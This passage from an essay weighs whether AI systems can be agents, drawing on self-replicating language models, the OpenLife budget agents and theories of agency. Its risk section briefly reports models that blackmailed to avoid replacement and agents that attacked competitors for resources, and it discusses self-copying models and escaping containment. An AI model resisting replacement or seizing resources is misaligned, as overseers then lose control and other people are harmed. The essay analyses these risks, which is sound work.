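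Jaeger answers that an algorithm's "digital ontology" includes every correlation in its data, however subtle, because the correlations were there before the algorithm found them. But on this definition, nothing anyone learns from data could count as new. People call Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion a discovery, even though he worked them out largely from Tycho Brahe's observations and the pattern was in Brahe's records before Kepler found it.

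Jaeger makes a stronger argument when he distinguishes small worlds from large ones, an idea he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, all information is explicit and all problems are well defined. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and they have to work out which problems matter. The distinction describes a real limitation of a program that only sees a prepared dataset. It applies less clearly to an AI agent that runs experiments or controls a robot, because such an agent keeps receiving information that nobody prepared for it.

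Simulated evolution provides some better evidence. In Avida, a computer world similar to Tierra, some programs evolve into parasites or predators, but simulations of this kind tend to stop becoming more complex after a while. Roli and colleagues attribute this to the fixed ontology, since Avida's creatures can eat only what its designers set up as possible food. The levelling off fits their argument, but it could also happen because these worlds are small and simple compared with the Earth.

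### Rosen's argument and a computable reply

Roli and colleagues also appeal to Rosen's account of organisms as systems that produce their own causes, which he called "closure to efficient causation". In his model, metabolism (f) turns materials (A) into products (B). A repair process (Φ) uses the products to make the metabolism, and the products in turn act on the metabolism to make the repair process:

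f(A) = B

Φ(B) = f

B(f) = Φ

Rosen believed he had proved that no computer could model this loop. He argued that a program would have to define each part in terms of another, and so would never finish.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, showed how to write the loop as a program. They used the lambda calculus, a formal language that can compute anything a Turing machine can. It allows the same expression to act as a function in one place and as an input in another. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives an equation with only f and A in it:

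f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

Let G be the function that turns any x into ((x(A))(x))(x(A)). The equation then becomes G(f) = f, so f is a fixed point of G, meaning that G leaves it unchanged. The lambda calculus has a standard operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any function. The solution is f = Y(G), and B and Φ follow from it. In programming terms, f outputs B, B outputs Φ, and Φ outputs f. Programmers routinely handle circular definitions like this.

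This undermines Rosen's proof, but it does not show that a computer can be an organism. Mossio and colleagues accept that no computer produces its own hardware by running, so a program can only simulate the loop. They also agree with Rosen that algorithms do not capture every process in nature, and they suspect that a fuller definition of life might be harder to compute. In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) report that closure itself is not controversial, but that Rosen's claim that nobody can simulate an organism has caused much argument.

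Roli and colleagues cite the 2009 model and attribute a weaker claim to Rosen. They take him to have shown that no single formal model captures everything an organism might do, although people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. But Gödel's result distinguishes people from computers only if people can do what formal systems cannot, which is the point in dispute.

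### Would a computable physics refute the argument?

If a program could calculate, as accurately as necessary, how all the matter in a person's body and surroundings behaves, it could reproduce whatever the person does, including finding a new use for an engine block. Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable, so they have to deny that physics is computable in this sense. Chance events would not be enough to support their conclusion, because a program with a source of random numbers can imitate them.

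This does not refute Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, because nobody has shown that physics is computable, but it does mean they need a premise about nature that their examples of engine blocks and screwdrivers do not supply. One candidate is strong emergence, the idea that a system can have properties that depend on its parts but do not reduce to them, which Haukedal (2025) links to Kauffman's view in *Emergence and Constraints*. Many philosophers and scientists reject strong emergence, and the argument about uses gives them no new reason to accept it.

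Kauffman and Roli looked for the missing premise in quantum physics. They point out that a statement cannot be both true and false but can be both possibly true and possibly false. They argue that classical physics describes only what is actual, so no classical system can model possible uses, and the mind must be partly quantum. The inference fails because a model does not have to share the features of what it represents. Ordinary computers, which are classical, produce weather forecasts that give a chance of rain and a chance of no rain.

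Kauffman and Roli cite parapsychology as evidence that the mind is quantum, drawing on *Is Brain-Mind Quantum?* (Kauffman and Radin, 2021). One set of data is supposed to show that random number generators around the world behave less randomly during events such as the death of Nelson Mandela. Another comes from 28 experiments in which people tried to change the outcome of a standard quantum experiment by thinking about it. Kauffman and Roli put the results at 7.3 and 5.2 sigma, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But such figures do not rule out faulty experiments or a biased choice of events, and parapsychology results have tended to replicate poorly.

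Quantum effects in the mind would not be enough to put it beyond the reach of algorithms, because a Turing machine can compute anything that a standard quantum computer can, although it may take far longer. Kauffman and Roli suggest that living cells might be "trans-Turing systems", which mix quantum and classical behaviour and go beyond both kinds of computer, but they present this as a possibility to investigate. The 2022 argument does not depend on the parapsychology and is stronger without it.

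### Tests of unusual uses

Psychologists have long used the Alternative Uses Task, which asks people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave it to 256 people and three chatbots, with a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle as the objects. The chatbots scored higher on average, though the best human answers matched or beat theirs. The MacGyver benchmark, which Yufei Tian and colleagues introduced the same year, is closer to the coconut problem. It has more than 1,600 practical problems, many of which require using an object in an unfamiliar way. Language models attempted a wide range of them but often proposed physically impossible actions.

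These results come from models that are now several generations old. They show that programs can suggest uses that people judge creative, which counts against the claim that algorithms cannot improvise at all. But the training text may have contained those uses, so the results do not establish whether they were new. The mistakes on MacGyver are evidence of poor physical knowledge, which better training might correct, rather than of a limit on all algorithms.

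### Mathematical discovery

Roli and colleagues use mathematics as an example of insight that goes beyond algorithms. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared the work to stumbling through a series of dark rooms, finding the light switch in each before moving on to the next. They say each move came from insight rather than deduction.

This was a risky example even in 2022. As they acknowledge, a finished proof is deductive. A program that tried every possible proof in a formal system would eventually prove any theorem provable in that system, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. The question was therefore whether a program could find hard proofs in a reasonable time, and programs now can. Physics World reports AI-led solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve for decades.

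A defender can reply that people had already posed these problems, and that a correct proof is a well-defined goal. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) similarly argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that AI agents can combine familiar ideas and explore an existing style or field, but cannot transform it so that new kinds of thought become possible. They take these three categories from the philosopher Margaret Boden, and they count a formula that GPT-5.2 derived in theoretical physics as extending a known pattern.

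But Wiles also took his problem from someone else, Pierre de Fermat, who had stated it more than three centuries earlier. Roli and colleagues say the insight was in the steps of the proof. If only posing the problem counts, Wiles's proof is no longer an example of what algorithms cannot do.

### What would count against the argument?

A defender can still maintain that no AI system has transformed a field in Boden's sense. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that an unprecedented artistic style would qualify, as would a new geometry as original as the non-Euclidean ones. They doubt that anyone can design a systematic test for this, and think people may only recognise such an achievement after it happens. The claim can still be refuted, but its standard for machines is much higher than the original argument's. Most people never create a new geometry, and Roli and colleagues credit even bacteria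 with a limited ability to find new uses.

A fairer test would use something like the coconut problem. Engineers could keep a full record of a robot's training, then give the robot a newly made object and a task that requires a property of the object found nowhere in the record. Roli and colleagues say that New Caledonian crows improvise when they solve puzzles with several steps, so a robot that did as well as a crow should count as improvising too. If the robot succeeded much more often than it would by random trial and error, the claim that algorithms cannot find new uses would be false in any ordinary sense. A defender could still say that the use was implicit in the robot's program, but then no result could count against the argument.

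## Could an AI system meet these conditions, and does it matter for risk?

Kauffman's conditions for agency are physical, so one can check whether a real system meets them. Under his 2000 definition, an agent must reproduce and carry out a work cycle. The later account of closure adds that a system must build its own constraints and maintain its own boundary.

Researchers have tried to give language models some of these abilities in two experiments. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, bred small models that copy themselves with occasional errors. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, gave six language-model agents a budget and treated running out of money as death.

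| System | Reproduces | Performs work cycles | Builds its own constraints | Maintains its own boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virus | Only inside a host | No | Only with the host's machinery | No |
| Ordinary language-model agent | No | Only its hardware does | Only stored text and code | No |
| Small self-copying models | Yes, in a supplied environment | Only the hardware does | Only code and weights | No |
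| OpenLife agents | No | Only the hardware does | Only stored text and code | No |

### Physical work in a data centre

A data centre does physical work. Fans push air, pumps move coolant, and every calculation moves electric charge through transistors. Many data centres also have chillers, which run a refrigeration cycle, roughly Carnot's engine in reverse. If the hardware counts as part of the AI system, the system performs work cycles, but like a steam engine, it does not reproduce.

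It also lacks closure. The transistors, wires and pipes constrain the current and coolant. A cell uses some of its work to build such constraints, but a data centre turns nearly all its electrical energy into heat and uses none of it to make transistors. A factory elsewhere makes the chips, and technicians replace the ones that fail. If the technicians left, the machines would go on calculating until they broke down, because the calculations don't repair them.

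Memory is a partial exception. When an AI agent saves a note, the computer does a little physical work to change the state of a storage device, and that change channels later calculations. But somebody else made the device, and saving notes does not keep it in working order.

A much larger system could meet all the conditions. If AI-controlled robots mined the raw materials, made the chips and ran the power stations, the whole complex would build its own constraints. If it also built more complexes like itself, it would meet Kauffman's 2000 definition. The autonomous agent would be the complex, though, with the language model as one of its parts.

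### Language models that reproduce

An AI agent with access to its own files can copy its weights. The copies are exact, so there is no variation for natural selection to act on. Kauffman's definition does not require variation, although his roughly Darwinian reading of "on its own behalf" suggests that it matters. Hintze asked whether a language model could reproduce in a way that allows evolution.

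The models in the main experiments were tiny, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights. Each model produces a text that is both a program that builds and trains a new model and the material that the new model memorises. The mathematician John von Neumann had proposed this double use of a description for self-reproducing machines. The new model then produces the text, and any mistakes it makes are mutations.

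Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each parent. In successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 were exact copies, and the rest had errors that broke the program. To see whether harmless errors would be inherited, Hintze added passages that the program ignores. One mutation there turned "ever" into "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring carried it. In another experiment, a population of 100 started from a copier that produced only about 5.5% exact offspring. After the models had competed for computing time for 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact.

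The models depend on an environment that Hintze calls "the box", which runs the program and extracts the text from the trained model. It treats every model alike and never edits the text. Hintze compares the box to the physics and chemistry around a cell, and elsewhere to the host cell that a virus needs. The host cell is the better comparison because the box includes a computer and the software to run programs on it, whereas a bacterium makes the ribosomes that read its own genes. These models therefore reproduce much as viruses do, and Kauffman's definition excludes viruses.

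Large models face a further obstacle because they cannot put everything they have learned into one text. A parent model instead has to train its offspring on a huge amount of writing that it generates. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model with 600 million weights. The largest training run used about 2 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and took two to three days on a single chip. The offspring could usually produce a working copy of the text needed for reproduction, but on standard tests it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing.

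Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better-taught offspring on a consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years. Even a small general-purpose model, let alone a leading one, cannot yet reproduce affordably in this way, though cheaper hardware could change that.

### Is a budget a metabolism?

The OpenLife agents were supposed to keep themselves going, though they did not reproduce. Each combined an existing language model with a long-term memory, internet access and a means of payment. Nobody assigned them tasks. Every call to the model used up some of the budget, so an agent had to save or earn money to keep running.

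Over about twelve weeks, the agents earned almost nothing. They started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May 2026 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned independently.

People supplied money, created accounts, repaired failures and made software changes that the agents requested. They also changed the agents' instructions. The original instructions were that each agent was an assistant and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this wording and described the agents as artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, and Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour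 that emerged by itself. They do not claim to have created artificial life, full autonomy, closure or autopoiesis.

The OpenLife paper calls the budget a metabolism. Roli and colleagues had rejected a similar use of the word for Avida, where programs process simulated nutrients to gain simulated energy, because that process has no closure. The word fits OpenLife somewhat better, since its computing uses real electricity and costs real money. Depending on money doesn't rule out having a metabolism, since people also need money to buy food.

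One problem with the comparison is that a cell and an OpenLife agent differ in what happens when the supply stops. A starving cell eventually falls apart, and feeding it afterwards does not help. When an OpenLife agent runs out of money, its files and the model's weights are still there, and somebody can pay to start it again. The agent's death is a rule that the researchers made and could suspend, and the allowance in effect did suspend it.

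The agents' spending did not rebuild their constraints either. Part of the price of a model call presumably pays for chips and technicians, but those would have been there even if the six agents had made no calls. The budget is better described as a goal that designers set and tied to a real cost.

The agents were not very good at pursuing this goal. Masumori and colleagues report that a language model that competently solves an assigned problem is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep it going. Their surroundings caused some of the agents' failure, since websites often require a phone number or proof that the user is human. But a bacterium looks for food without being told to, while these agents became more active only after people changed their instructions and software.

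### Agency without life

None of these shortcomings counts against agency if agency does not require life, and the philosopher Patrick Butlin has defended accounts on which it does not. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. A supervised system learns to match the correct answers in a set of examples, while a reinforcement learning system tries out actions and learns from rewards, so it becomes sensitive to how useful an action is for reaching a goal. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that systems which use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons.

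In *The agency in language agents* (2024), Butlin extends this approach to language models. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, his test counts a system as an agent if its sensitivity to the usefulness of its outputs can explain what it does. The system must be able to change in response to information about its goals, and so get better at reaching them over several steps. On this test, a chatbot without further training is a borderline case, and one that developers have trained on human ratings qualifies with some reservations. Programs that evaluate their own attempts and learn from them clearly qualify.

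A bacterium might not pass Butlin's test. If it swims towards sugar by a fixed mechanism, it evolved that behaviour rather than learning it. Butlin's test could therefore count some software as agents when Kauffman would not, and leave out some organisms that he considers agents.

Butlin does not conclude that these programs want anything. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. This disposition drives the man's behaviour, but it hardly seems to be a desire. According to the slides, Butlin thinks a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and develop in a way that tends to make a system's desires fit together. He thinks existing language agents probably do not meet these requirements. Roli and colleagues treat having goals and wanting things as nearly the same, so their account does not allow for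 a system that has one without the other.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take an intermediate view. They set three conditions for an agent:

1. It produces or sustains itself as a distinct individual.
2. Its standards of success come from that self-maintenance.
3. It is the source of its interactions with its surroundings.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model fails the first two, because people maintain it and choose what it learns to do. It partly meets the third. The model runs only when prompted, but its output then becomes part of its input, and memory and tools give it more influence over what happens next. They call it an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation without being an agent.

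Their account is less tied to metabolism than Jaeger's. They think that a person's habits also form a self-sustaining network, because acting on a habit strengthens it. This seems to leave room for a machine to become an agent without building its own body, if its activity sustained something like a network of habits. The OpenLife agents took a small step in this direction by rewriting the files that describe who they are, which the model reads each time it starts up.

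Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, give a reason to doubt that such files are enough. A slight change in wording can alter what a language-model agent does, and its memory is text that somebody can shorten or rearrange, so it can be hard to tell whether the same agent has persisted from one session to the next. This objection does not depend on whether the system is alive, and engineers might overcome it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, likewise hold that language models are not yet agents but that combining existing designs might produce one.

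### Facts or the word "agency"?

Much of this dispute is about what "agent" means. Kauffman and Butlin could agree that a language model does not make its own chips and that it can choose steps towards a goal, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Kauffman holds that definitions are useful or useless rather than true or false, which suggests that both uses of the word could be legitimate. Wong (2025) complains that writers on AI often assume that artificial systems can act without asking whether artificial agency is possible. The complaint is fair, but whether artificial agency is possible depends on which kind of agency they mean.

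Some of the disagreement is factual and does not depend on what an AI system is called. The argument about new uses implies that organisms can do things no algorithm can, and experiments could count against that. Researchers can also measure how consistently an AI agent pursues a goal when the wording of its instructions changes.

### From "no agency" to "little risk"

The choice of word matters more when people use it to draw conclusions about safety. Roli and colleagues say that fears of AI as a threat to humanity's existence are "greatly exaggerated". They argue that general intelligence is not close, and that no machine will want to replace people because machines of the present kind will not want anything.

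The second reason needs a further premise, that only something with wants could do harm on that scale. Viruses are a counterexample, since they fail almost every condition in the table but have killed many millions of people. Hintze warns that small evolving language models also deserve attention, because they are cheap and selection could adapt them to harmful tasks. In one of the experiments, selection for fast copying favoured a mutant that could not produce working offspring, and the whole population died out, although nothing in it wanted this to happen.

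Planning does not require wanting either, so it does not help a defender who might object that viruses, unlike the machines people fear, do not make plans. A chess program has no stake in the game, but it still sets traps for its opponent. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that systems able to carry out long tasks will tend to want things in a behaviourist sense, which concerns how a system acts and not what it feels or needs.

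Even a machine with no need to survive might resist being switched off, because staying in operation helps with almost any task. Masumori and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on models that, in tests, resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced, although the models had no metabolism to protect. They also cite an earlier simulation in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes attacked competitors instead of carrying out their assigned tasks. Masumori and colleagues did not see the OpenLife agents try to seize resources or escape containment, but they do not offer this as a guarantee of safety, because people were monitoring the agents and could stop them at any time.

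Roli and colleagues call regulation urgent and think the main danger is that narrow algorithms will change society and weaken people's agency. They give Facebook as their example. They are also apprehensive about robots made from living cells, and they concede that an AI able to choose its own goals might be uncontrollable. They go too far in saying that such an AI would, by definition, not share human interests, since people choose their own goals and often choose to help one another. But even if agency would make AI more dangerous, AI without agency is not necessarily safe.

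Noble and Noble (2025) make a similar argument in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*. They argue that agency depends on the way organisms harness chance at every level, from the channels in their cells to their social lives, and that present AI does nothing comparable. They therefore see the risk in research that might create artificial agency by accident. There is a good case for regulating such research, but doing so would not prevent harm from systems they would not count as agents, such as the models that resorted to blackmail.

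Barandiaran and Almendros also deny that language models are agents, but they warn that people who dismiss these systems as simple statistical machines tend to blame the risks on hype and overlook what the systems can do. Denying that AI systems are agents bears more clearly on responsibility. If only agents can be responsible, as Noble and Noble argue, then the people who build and run an AI system have to answer for the harm it causes.
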